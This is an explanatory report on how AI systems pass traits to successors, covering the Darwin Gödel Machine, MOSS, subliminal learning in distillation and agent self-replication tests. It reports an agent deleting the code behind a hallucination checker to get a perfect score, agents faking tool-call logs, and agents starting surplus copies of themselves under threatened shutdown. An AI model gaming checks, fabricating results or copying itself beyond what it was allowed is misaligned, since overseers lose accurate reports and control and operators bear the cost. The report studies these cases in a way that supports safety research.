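Irregular recommends that organisations control whether an agent may change the model and how they evaluate and approve the result. If a person had to approve each new model, as some self-rewriting agents require for changes to their code, each replacement would be a human choice. An automatic test would take less human effort, but a test that covered only kelp would pass the model that had lost its refusal. Even a careful reviewer would have incomplete information, since Irregular warns that the full effects of training are difficult to determine.

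A single replacement also falls far short of sustained evolution, which would require a change that affects how readily later agents retrain their models. For example, fine-tuning might happen to weaken a model's habit of asking before it alters a shared system. Agents running on the new model would then retrain it more often, and their successors would tend to inherit the weaker habit. It could persist because it leads to more retraining, even if every operator disliked it. This is speculation, and the wider research on self-improvement gives only limited support for it. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that AI systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

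## The Darwin Gödel Machine: coding agents selected by a benchmark

Irregular's agent replaced its model once, during a repair. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system that repeats a similar step dozens of times. A coding agent rewrites its own code, the system tests each new version on programming problems, and a written rule gives the better versions more chances to write successors.

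The name refers to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues rely on test scores instead. They also don't change the models' weights, because training a new model every round would cost too much. Within an experiment, all the agents run on the same commercial models, and they inherit and alter only the scaffold.

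### How an agent becomes a parent

The archive starts with a single agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The program draws a parent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on its test score and on how many working children it already has.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a problem the parent failed to solve. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
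3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding problems. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest agents in the SWE-bench experiment get another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. Otherwise the program discards it.

If an agent solves a share a of its problems and has n working children, its weight in the draw is

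1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor favors agents with high scores, and the second lowers the weight of agents that already have many working children. A childless agent that solves 50% of its problems has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be drawn. An agent with a perfect score cannot be drawn.

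An agent can enter the archive with a poor score, but it is then unlikely to be chosen as a parent. Keeping such agents seems to have helped, since the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that did worse than its parent. Losing the ability to edit code ends a line. In the main experiment, only 51% of the new agents kept that ability.

### What 80 rounds achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

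| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the improvement was from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The fourth row is the most informative about heredity. When the starting agent did all the rewriting, so that no child could use its improved skills to make the next one, SWE-bench scores still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the evidence that better coders also make better successors. It is weaker than the evidence for the full 30-point gain, because the only repeat runs reported are for the full system on Polyglot.

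Most of the improvements were things a human programmer might have added. One agent gained a tool for replacing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and many later agents built on this change. Others learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The agent selected using SWE-bench kept its advantage with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% against the starting agent's 19.0%. The agent selected using Polyglot had used OpenAI's o3-mini in its tests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it scored 33.3%, only slightly above the starting agent's 32.0%.

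These results are from 2025 and used models that are now old. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists later systems, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. A system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3% on the same set and 93.3% on Polyglot. The systems use different underlying models, so we can't tell from the scores which selection method works best. Leading models now come close to solving all of SWE-bench, according to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark.

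The Huxley-Gödel Machine also changed the rule for choosing parents. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), it scores an agent by the performance of the agent and all its descendants. This brings the score closer to biological fitness, because good descendants raise an agent's score even if it is a mediocre coder itself.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without calling the tool. One produced a log of six passing tests that it had never run. Such a log then became part of what the agent read later, so it could wrongly conclude that its change had passed, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains. (Sakana AI is a company that helped develop the system.)

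Zhang and colleagues tried to select against this fault in a separate run of 150 rounds. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code put special markers in the record. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call and the agent lost points. The best possible score was 2.

One agent scored 1.67 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried fixes such as deleting invented results. Another agent scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications because it had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool calls, but the checker could no longer detect them.

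The researchers wanted agents that really used their tools, so they would have preferred the agent that scored 1.67, but the checker ranked the other one first. Like the reassuring model in the router example, that agent won because the measure didn't fully capture what people wanted.

Under the main experiments' rule for choosing parents, a perfect score would have kept this agent from having more children, though presumably nobody designed the rule to stop cheating. An agent that cheated its way to 95% would have been one of the most likely parents in the archive, and its children would have inherited the cheat in their code.

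Keeping the test secret is a common precaution. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes a later system, AIDE², that keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Secrecy seems to help, since Zhang and colleagues saw more gaming when agents could read the checking code, but the agent that removed the markers had not seen that code.

There is no sign that gaming produced the main results. The o1 model that proposed improvements could see the private tests for each failed problem, so it might have passed on the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and the agents' code and found no hard-coded solutions. The SWE-bench agent also scored twice as high as the starting agent on Polyglot, where memorised SWE-bench answers would not have helped.

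### Breeding or something wilder?

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues published a paper on what they call evolvable AI. Its abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, describes this as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. They name the Darwin Gödel Machine as the most innovative of several techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, in which no human sets the standard of success. They stress that the machine's search is open-ended and that it improves its ability to write code as well as its scores.

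Boudry disagrees because people designed SWE-bench and Polyglot, success on them largely determines which agents have offspring, and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He contrasts this with Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody gives these programs a task, and some have evolved into parasites, or into parasites of parasites. He thinks the Darwin Gödel Machine is more like corn breeding, even though software does the breeder's work.

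During a SWE-bench run, which takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000, no person picks a parent, approves a change or looks at a child before it enters the archive. Nobody decided that agents should have a text-replacement tool, for example. The algorithm chooses one agent over another by a weighted random draw.

But the weights come from a test that people wrote and other people selected, so Boudry is right about who set the standard, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is a clear case of delegated criterion. There is some direct evidence that a different test would have produced a different winner. The agent bred on Polyglot scores only 24.5% on SWE-bench, about half the score of the agent bred on SWE-bench. The difference on Polyglot is small, with the SWE-bench agent scoring 28.9% and the Polyglot agent 30.7%. The researchers could also have stopped the process at any time, since the agents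 ran in isolated environments with strict time limits.

He is less accurate when he writes that humans determine which agents get discarded. Agents aren't removed from the archive for low scores, but a filter removes those that can no longer edit code. People wrote that filter too, but this hardly matters, because an agent that can't edit code couldn't produce a child anyway. This part of the selection directly favours the ability to reproduce, as in Tierra. That does no harm here, since the researchers want agents that edit code well, but it would work the same way if they didn't.

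Müller and colleagues also argue in their reply that even when humans do the breeding, they can evaluate a complex system only by its outward behaviour, which limits their chance of finding rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that breeders have nearly always worked this way, selecting dogs for their looks and temperament without knowing any genetics.

The missing markers suggest that the comparison with dogs is too pessimistic about finding unwanted traits. The score could not distinguish the cheating agent from an honest one, but the archive keeps every change to the code, and the researchers found the trick by reading those changes. Medieval breeders had no such record. The comparison also seems too optimistic, because a dog cannot alter the judge's scorecard, while this agent could edit the code that produced the evidence against it. Reading the changes also works only while people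 have time to do it, and it does not reveal habits stored in the weights.

Boudry's reply fits some newer systems less well. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score, so the method can work on tasks that no fixed benchmark can mark, such as writing papers and proofs. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that the evaluator stays fixed during each phase, and that a new one can replace it only by doing better on trusted examples with known answers. People therefore supply the examples used to choose between tests, rather than writing the test itself. This is still a delegated criterion, but a more remote one. Two evaluators might agree on every trusted example but disagree on many other cases, where nobody has chosen which evaluator's judgement the agents should satisfy.

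### MOSS and the user's consent

Benchmarks are of limited use for improving an assistant that somebody already relies on, because its owner wants it to stop making particular mistakes. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites such an assistant's source code but needs the user's permission before the new version goes live.

MOSS works on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people reach through Slack, Discord and other channels. It collects conversations that went badly, using periodic scans and user complaints. An external coding agent then finds a likely cause, plans a repair and writes it, with a review after the plan and another after the code. MOSS tests the repaired assistant on the same requests in an isolated copy. If the results are good enough, it asks the user for approval before swapping in the new version. It keeps the user's data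 and returns to the old version if the new one fails basic health checks in the first 90 seconds.

In the published test, one cycle raised the average score on four office tasks from 0.25 to 0.61, where 0.75 is a pass. The tasks involved checking support tickets against deadlines and tracing failed restocking jobs. The repair added 177 lines to the code that handles the assistant's tool use and did not change the underlying model. Cai and colleagues used the same four tasks to prompt the repair and to measure it, so the gain shows that MOSS can fix a fault it has been shown, but doesn't show that the assistant improved in general. Software gave the consent automatically in this run so that the test could finish without a person.

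In MOSS as designed, a person decides each time whether a new version replaces the current one, a decision the user of the Darwin Gödel Machine never makes. But in MOSS a model also picks the four to seven points on which each task is judged, whereas people set the standard in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The user can ask to see the plan, the code changes and the scores. Someone who only wants the assistant to handle restocking properly may not be able to assess 177 lines of code, and will probably go by the scores. They can still block a new version, but by consenting they mostly accept a standard that a model wrote. The health checks don't solve this problem, because they test whether the assistant is running, not whether it behaves well.

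### AI-written code inside AI companies

The companies that train the leading models are making the largest effort to have AI build AI. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That figure counts lines that went into production, while Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included.

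The 80% figure measures how much of the code Claude wrote. People could still be making all of the decisions about what to build, which version to keep, and which model to train and release, or very few of them. Anthropic's codebase also contains much besides the code that trains models. In the terms of the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude supplies most of the variation. A lineage that writes much of the code for its own descendants is new and important, and this report later uses a mathematical model to explore where it might lead.

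The essay's other evidence is more useful on this point, and in most of it people set the standard. When Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, it sets the goal and the correctness checks in advance. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

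Favaro and Clark also write that people remain better at choosing goals and judging which results to trust, but their evidence for this is mixed. At 129 points where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggested next step was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better about 20% of the time.

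Claude already does some of the judging at Anthropic. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can enter the codebase, and a Claude judge decides whether a coding session counts as a success in Anthropic's statistics. People still review code, but they have become a bottleneck because the models produce it so quickly. Anthropic could slow down or let the automated reviewer decide more cases. If it lets the reviewer decide more cases for the code that trains and tests new models, a Claude model will help select what goes into the next one. The preference for related models that Awuni and colleagues found among AI judges would then matter much more than it does in a router.

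## Traits that pass from one model to the next through distillation

A model that reviews code can influence its successors by deciding what goes into them or by writing the text they learn from. In *distillation*, developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. They usually want a small model that does a job nearly as well as a large one and costs less to run. Experiments since 2025 show that the student can also acquire traits of the teacher that nobody can find in the training text.

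Suppose the company with the help desk wants a cheap model for routine questions. Its engineers could distil one like this:

1. They choose a teacher that answers tickets well and a smaller model to be the student.
2. They give the teacher thousands of old tickets and collect its answers.
3. They filter the answers, throwing out any that are wrong, rude or badly formatted.
4. They fine-tune the student to predict the remaining answers, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

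Engineers who have the teacher's weights can train the student on more than the teacher's text. At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the student can learn to match all of these probabilities instead of only the token the teacher picked. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token.

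The third step does not always let people decide which traits to pass on. The student can become rude even if the engineers remove every rude answer.

### A preference for owls, carried by numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, and *Nature* published a version in 2026. They told a language model that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the replies that were correctly formatted lists of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. Afterwards the copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. The effect also appeared when the first model wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

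The same method passed on misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers and users want. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that student models picked up violent tendencies from training data that never mentioned violence.

Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so Cloud and colleagues trained control students on numbers from a copy with no instruction about owls. They also looked for a hidden message in the data by asking language models to judge the numbers and by putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that neither method could identify the trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that shuffling the numbers across all the replies sharply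 reduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The signal therefore seems to have depended more on the order of the numbers, or on which prompt they answered, than on a few specific numbers.

Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that started training from different random weights. They proved a theorem that helps explain why.

### The theorem on shared starting weights

The theorem applies to a teacher and a student that begin with identical weights. Roughly, if the student takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any subject, its weights can't move away from the teacher's and will normally move towards them.

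Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give a compact version. Let θ₀ be the list of weights that both models start with, and let Δ be the change that training makes to the teacher, so that the teacher ends at θ₀ + Δ. Let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ. A student at θ₀ that takes one training step to reduce the difference changes its weights in proportion to

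JᵀJΔ.

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by Δ, weight by weight, and add up the results:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The sum is a squared length, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs that the student copies. This holds whatever the outputs are about, so they can be lists of numbers, as long as the teacher's change alters those numbers at least slightly.

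A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both start at 0. The visible output is a + b, and the strength of some hidden trait is a. Training gives the teacher the trait by raising a to 1, which also raises its visible output to 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns only from the teacher's output. Ordinary training raises both of its weights equally until they add up to 1, so the student ends with a = 0.5, or half of the trait. In this tiny model, every later student that starts from 0 and learns from the previous student also ends with a = 0.5, because the output it has to match is still 1.

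Suppose instead that the student is a different model, whose visible output is also a + b but whose trait is a − b. Copying the teacher's output again moves both weights to 0.5, but the trait stays at 0. Two networks that start from different random weights differ in a similar way, because the same weight has different effects in each. The student's step now depends on its own table of effects, so the sum above is no longer a square. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect transfer between such models, though it doesn't rule it out.

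Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested the idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had some extra outputs that its training ignored. The student was trained only to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise, without any digits or labels. It still recognised digits much better than chance, provided it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

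The theorem has two limits. First, it covers a single step, whereas real distillation takes many, each from slightly different weights. Zhang and Chen found that the student's performance rose and then fell as the teacher moved further from the shared start. Second, the outputs that the student copies must reflect the trait. In another of their tests, the teachers had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the students copied only how the teachers classified digits. Students picked up about 41% of the confusion in one small, simple network, but almost none in convolutional networks, a standard design for images.

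The owl experiment also differs from the theorem's setting because the teacher got its preference from an instruction, with no change to its weights. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with fine-tuned teachers too, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both kinds of teacher. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activity in a fairly constant direction, and a student trained on the resulting numbers learns a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait passed to the student.

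### How reliably traits pass on

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), researchers at the University of Zurich repeated the animal experiment with open-weight models and confirmed the main result. They also tested whether a preference for a politician would pass to the student. Students of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 named Donald Trump in about 78% of their answers when trained on numbers from a teacher told to favour him, compared with about 0.06% when trained on ordinary numbers. Qwen had refused to name a politician 20–25% of the time, and the students refused less often.

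Other results were much weaker. Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect for any trait. Qwen students named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. Traits passed less well through chess moves than through numbers. The side effects could also be easy to notice, since about half of the Qwen students' replies in the animal tests no longer gave a clean answer.

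Blank and colleagues can partly predict which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, they added the corresponding direction to a model's internal activity and checked whether the model then favoured that animal. This had no effect for four animals, and preferences for those four did not pass to students either. A student seems able to pick up a trait only if the model represents it strongly. Related traits may also transfer in clusters, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found.

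Transfer also depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the effect usually disappears when training can change all of a model's weights, but is strong when training changes only a small set of added weights. Most of these experiments use the second method, which needs fewer computing resources. We might have expected the opposite result, because a more restricted student has less capacity to learn anything extra. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model, so the restriction isn't always necessary.

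Tang and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of whether the teacher and student must share a starting point. They used numbers to pass animal preferences from teacher to student in Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models with well-documented training. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student was, and the median increase in that probability among those students.

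| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 points |

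Traits can pass between models that start from different weights, and far more students pick them up than chance would produce. But the typical increase in a trait is tiny compared with the increase between copies of one model. The strongest cross-model results in Pythia models often came after training so long that the students got worse at ordinary language, which few developers would accept.

On-policy distillation passed preferences between different models more consistently. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs. However, the teacher's probabilities cover words like "bear" even when the text has nothing to do with animals. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the comparison between teacher and student, the effect fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between two sizes of Pythia. Much of this transfer is therefore easier to explain than the transfer through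 numbers.

These results suggest that hidden traits pass most easily between models that share starting weights. The most common kind of distillation, from a large model to a small one, doesn't meet this condition because the two models have different numbers of weights. The condition is met when a company trains a model on text from a specialised version of the same model. It can also be met between companies that build on the same open-weight model, as many developers on Hugging Face do.

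Developers who check a model for hidden traits may not know which traits to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and blocking a trait that developers haven't identified in advance. The tests used only one model. The method also assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, so it might miss a trait that appears only in special circumstances. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) instead identifies the trait from changes in the student's weights, which doesn't require seeing the training data.

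### Selection for skill, selection of owls

When people pick a teacher model for its skill and the student model also acquires a preference for owls, it is unclear whether they selected the preference. The philosopher Elliott Sober draws a helpful distinction in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is *selection for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better. There is *selection of* a trait when individuals that have it do better on average, for whatever reason.

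Sober's illustration is a toy that belonged to his son, in a 1984 passage that the blog Hodges' Model (2017) reproduces. The toy is a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from the top disc to the bottom one. Shaking the cylinder sends the smallest balls to the bottom. If all the smallest balls are green, there is selection of green balls, but the toy selects for small size, because a small red ball would fall just as far and a large green one would stay near the top.

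A developer might choose a teacher model by its score on a coding test, and the winner might happen to favour owls. If the student inherits both traits, there was selection for coding skill but only selection of the preference for owls, because an equally skilled teacher that favoured eagles would have done just as well.

In Irregular's kelp experiment, the loss of a refusal also spread alongside a skill that somebody wanted, but the operator had said nothing about refusals. In distillation, a trait can spread even when people try to stop it. A student model may still acquire its teacher's preference for owls when the developer knows about the preference, doesn't want it and deletes every reply that mentions owls.

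Nobody would have trained the student without the demand for coding skill, so a defender of the reduction claim could correctly reply that this demand caused all of this. But the demand explains only why this teacher had a student. It doesn't explain which animal the student favours, because it would account equally well for a student that favoured eagles. If the developers had found the preference in time and picked another teacher, their wishes would have determined the outcome. Human preference therefore explains less as traits get harder to detect.

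The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued against the distinction. He claimed that when two traits always occur together, there is a fact about which one selection favours only if a mind does the choosing or there are laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature has neither. Sober answers that the question is about causes, and that the holes in the toy's discs show which trait is the cause there. Distillation is an easier case than most in biology because an experimenter can separate the traits. They could train a second teacher with the same coding skill but no interest in owls, then check whether the developer's test ranks it lower.

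A hidden trait can sometimes help a model get chosen as the next teacher. Suppose the trait were a habit of flattering whoever grades a coding test, and the grader were a language model that gave extra points for flattery. Models with the habit would be chosen as teachers more often, and some of their students would inherit it and become teachers themselves. The test would then select for flattery, although its designers wanted coding skill. A preference for owls, by contrast, spreads only as long as it happens to accompany something useful.

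### When a rival chooses the teacher

So far the same developer has controlled both models, but a company can also distil a competitor's model by paying for access and saving the answers. On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of doing this. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It also alleges that they used a grey market of proxy services to get round geographic restrictions, and that they broke the American developers' terms of use.

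The advisory accepts that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, and China's Ministry of Commerce based its reply on the same point. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a ministry spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral practice common among developers everywhere, including in the United States. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a company can use a standard technique on a model it has no permission to copy.

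It is also unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it makes training a leading model much faster and cheaper. Anthropic has published figures on campaigns against Claude, which it attributes to seven Chinese labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that these figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The number of tokens taken is a poor guide to their effect. A better test would compare two versions of the same Chinese model, one trained with American models' outputs and one without, but only the companies could easily run it.

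If the accusations are right, Claude and GPT have descendants, in the broad sense of a lineage, that Anthropic and OpenAI did not want. But people still chose each one. Someone at each Chinese company picked a teacher model, paid for its answers and could presumably explain why. If they had picked a different teacher, the company's models would have inherited different abilities. The reduction claim fits this case well, as long as "human preference" can mean the preference of whoever does the copying. This isn't unpermitted spread on the scale of human involvement either, because the Chinese companies have authority over the machines that run their student models, even if they broke the terms on which they got the data.

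A model's makers can try to stop others from distilling it by closing their accounts, but the advisory describes systems that automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. The makers also can't recall a student model that has already finished training, especially if its weights are public.

Hidden traits probably pass less strongly between rivals than within a company. A Chinese student and an American teacher usually have different starting weights, and a customer who buys answers generally gets text without the full set of probabilities. Blank and colleagues' explanation also depends on the two models representing a trait in similar ways, and they found little sign of that between Qwen and OLMo. A student that trains on millions of Claude's answers can still learn visible habits, such as their tone, their typical mistakes and the way they decline a request, because these appear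 in the text.

### Text from teachers that nobody chose

Distillation can also happen by accident. People publish text written by models, and developers collect it from the web and train later models on it. A shop owner who pays for product descriptions written by a model, because shopping assistants favor them, may be adding to a later model's training data without intending to.

In this kind of distillation, a model's influence depends partly on how much of its text people publish and how much of that passes the developers' filters. A model that writes twice as many words per request could contribute up to twice as much text, even if readers would have preferred shorter answers. The text is collected under standing permission, because developers let a program gather pages without deciding which models' text it should gather. When they add a filter, part of the selection becomes a delegated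 criterion. If the filter is a language model that favours machine-written prose, as the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment mostly did, it will let through more of that prose than a human editor would.

The share of web text that models have written is hard to establish, because edited machine text looks much like human text and leading developers rarely publish their training data. Stock phrases and common errors are likely to pass to later models through this text, because a model can learn them directly from the text without any hidden signal.

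Most of the evidence suggests that hidden traits transfer weakly through web text. The web mixes the output of many models with human writing, and people edit what they publish. Hadley and Gultepe note that paraphrasing or shuffling the data destroys the signal. A new model will also usually have different starting weights from the models whose text it is trained on. However, Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens the effect, and developers train on enormous amounts. Draganov and colleagues have also passed preferences between different model families through ordinary prose, after filtering out references to the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this as possible when the prompts cover a wide range of subjects, as web text does. But in these experiments one teacher with one trait produces the data, whereas web text comes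 from many sources.

A model can also pass on a trait by choosing text instead of writing it. Aden-Ali and colleagues used a model with a certain preference to score existing examples, then trained students on the examples that agreed best with that model. The students acquired the preference, even when they belonged to a different model family.

Even random numbers can give a student model a preference. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), the training data came from a computer's random number generator instead of a teacher model. The researchers estimated how each number would shift the student's choice of favourite animal, then removed the numbers that would shift it away from a chosen animal, such as elephants. Students trained on the remaining numbers named elephants more often. The result is preliminary, and the numbers that worked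 differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random starts.

An automatic filter could therefore change a model's traits by selecting text that no model wrote and that looks harmless line by line. The coding agent that retrained its own model on examples it had picked could have changed that model's traits in the same way.

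## Extra copies and copied habits in fleets of running agents

Distillation works through training, so a trait that spreads this way reaches users only when a new model goes into service. Running agents can spread copies of themselves or their habits within minutes. An agent that manages a website might start five more instances of itself to handle a rush of visitors. An agent that reads another agent's code might start using a shortcut it finds there.

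On the website, the number of running copies rises, and each new copy has the same weights and instructions as the original, along with any traits that nobody has noticed. When an agent picks up a shortcut, the number of copies stays the same, but the habit becomes more common among them. Habits can also pass between models from different companies, since an agent only has to read another agent's work. Copied weights last as long as someone keeps the file, whereas a habit that an agent has only read about may disappear when its task ends.

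### Agents that start more of themselves

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested how many copies agents start when their instructions don't mention copying. (A different team built the Darwin Gödel Machine.) They ran each agent as a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines whose software starts and stops copies of a program on request. A copy of an open-weight agent included the model's weights. A copy of an agent based on a closed model, such as Claude, included only the scaffold and settings, and called the same model over the internet.

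In the heavy-load test, the service slowed down and the agent had to restore it to a healthy state. Three running copies were enough to do this. In the termination test, an automatic process kept shrinking the agent's service to free up resources, and the agent had to keep the service available. The intended solution was to set up a separate service that the process wouldn't touch.

The study measures excess copying in two ways. The *Overuse Rate* is the share of trials in which an agent starts more copies than the task needs. The *Aggregate Overuse Count* is the total number of copies it starts across all trials. If a task needs two new copies and an agent starts 2, 2, 4 and 9 in four trials, its rate is 50% and its count is 17. An agent that starts three every time has a rate of 100% but a count of only 12, because it exceeds the need by just one copy per trial.

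The count is harder to interpret than the rate. Its formula includes the copies that the task needs, so an agent that made no mistakes would still score 8 in this example. But in the termination test, several models made copies in most trials and still scored zero, so the count there seems to leave out the necessary copies.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the 21 models they tested have a strong tendency to copy themselves without control. Three of the 21 are the same model tested again with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. Fourteen of them overused copies in at least five of their ten trials in one test or the other. The table gives the Overuse Rates for some of the models.

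| Model | Heavy load | Threatened termination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Average of all 21 | 34% | 32% |

The average hardly differs between the tests, although the models rank differently. If the threat of termination triggered a general survival drive, we would expect overuse to rise in most models. Qwen 2.5 made copies in eight of its ten termination trials but put them all in the service that was being shut down, so its 0% rate doesn't show restraint. The tests are also only loosely comparable, because the termination test counts a redundant new service as overuse. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

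### A drive to persist, or poor planning?

The best evidence for a drive to persist comes from a variation of the heavy-load test. When the researchers told agents not to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When they added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three trials and overused in two. Zhang and colleagues see a worrying tendency to ignore constraints when self-preservation is at stake. But this is a difference of one or two trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under either version. The threat also implies that finishing the task is very important, which might lead an agent to break a rule even if it didn't care about being shut down.

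The agents' command logs fit poor planning better than an attempt to survive. One agent running on Qwen3 8B looked up the first service on a list instead of its own, then raised that service to five copies and later to ten. These copies could not have helped the agent survive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement with three copies, then set up another when it saw that the old service was still shrinking.

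Reasoning before acting also reduced overuse under heavy load, from 70% to 50% for Qwen3 8B and from 100% to 80% for Qwen3 32B. Each drop amounts to two trials, but one log shows how reasoning could help. After adding one copy, the agent considered that its load figures might be out of date and checked before adding more. An agent that wanted more copies for their own sake would have had little reason to check.

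A planning mistake adds as many copies as a survival drive would, and the operator pays for them either way. The copies a service needs fall under a delegated criterion, because the operator asked for a healthy load and the agent worked out how to achieve it. The surplus copies meet no standard that anyone set, and they exist because the operator gave the agent standing permission to start them.

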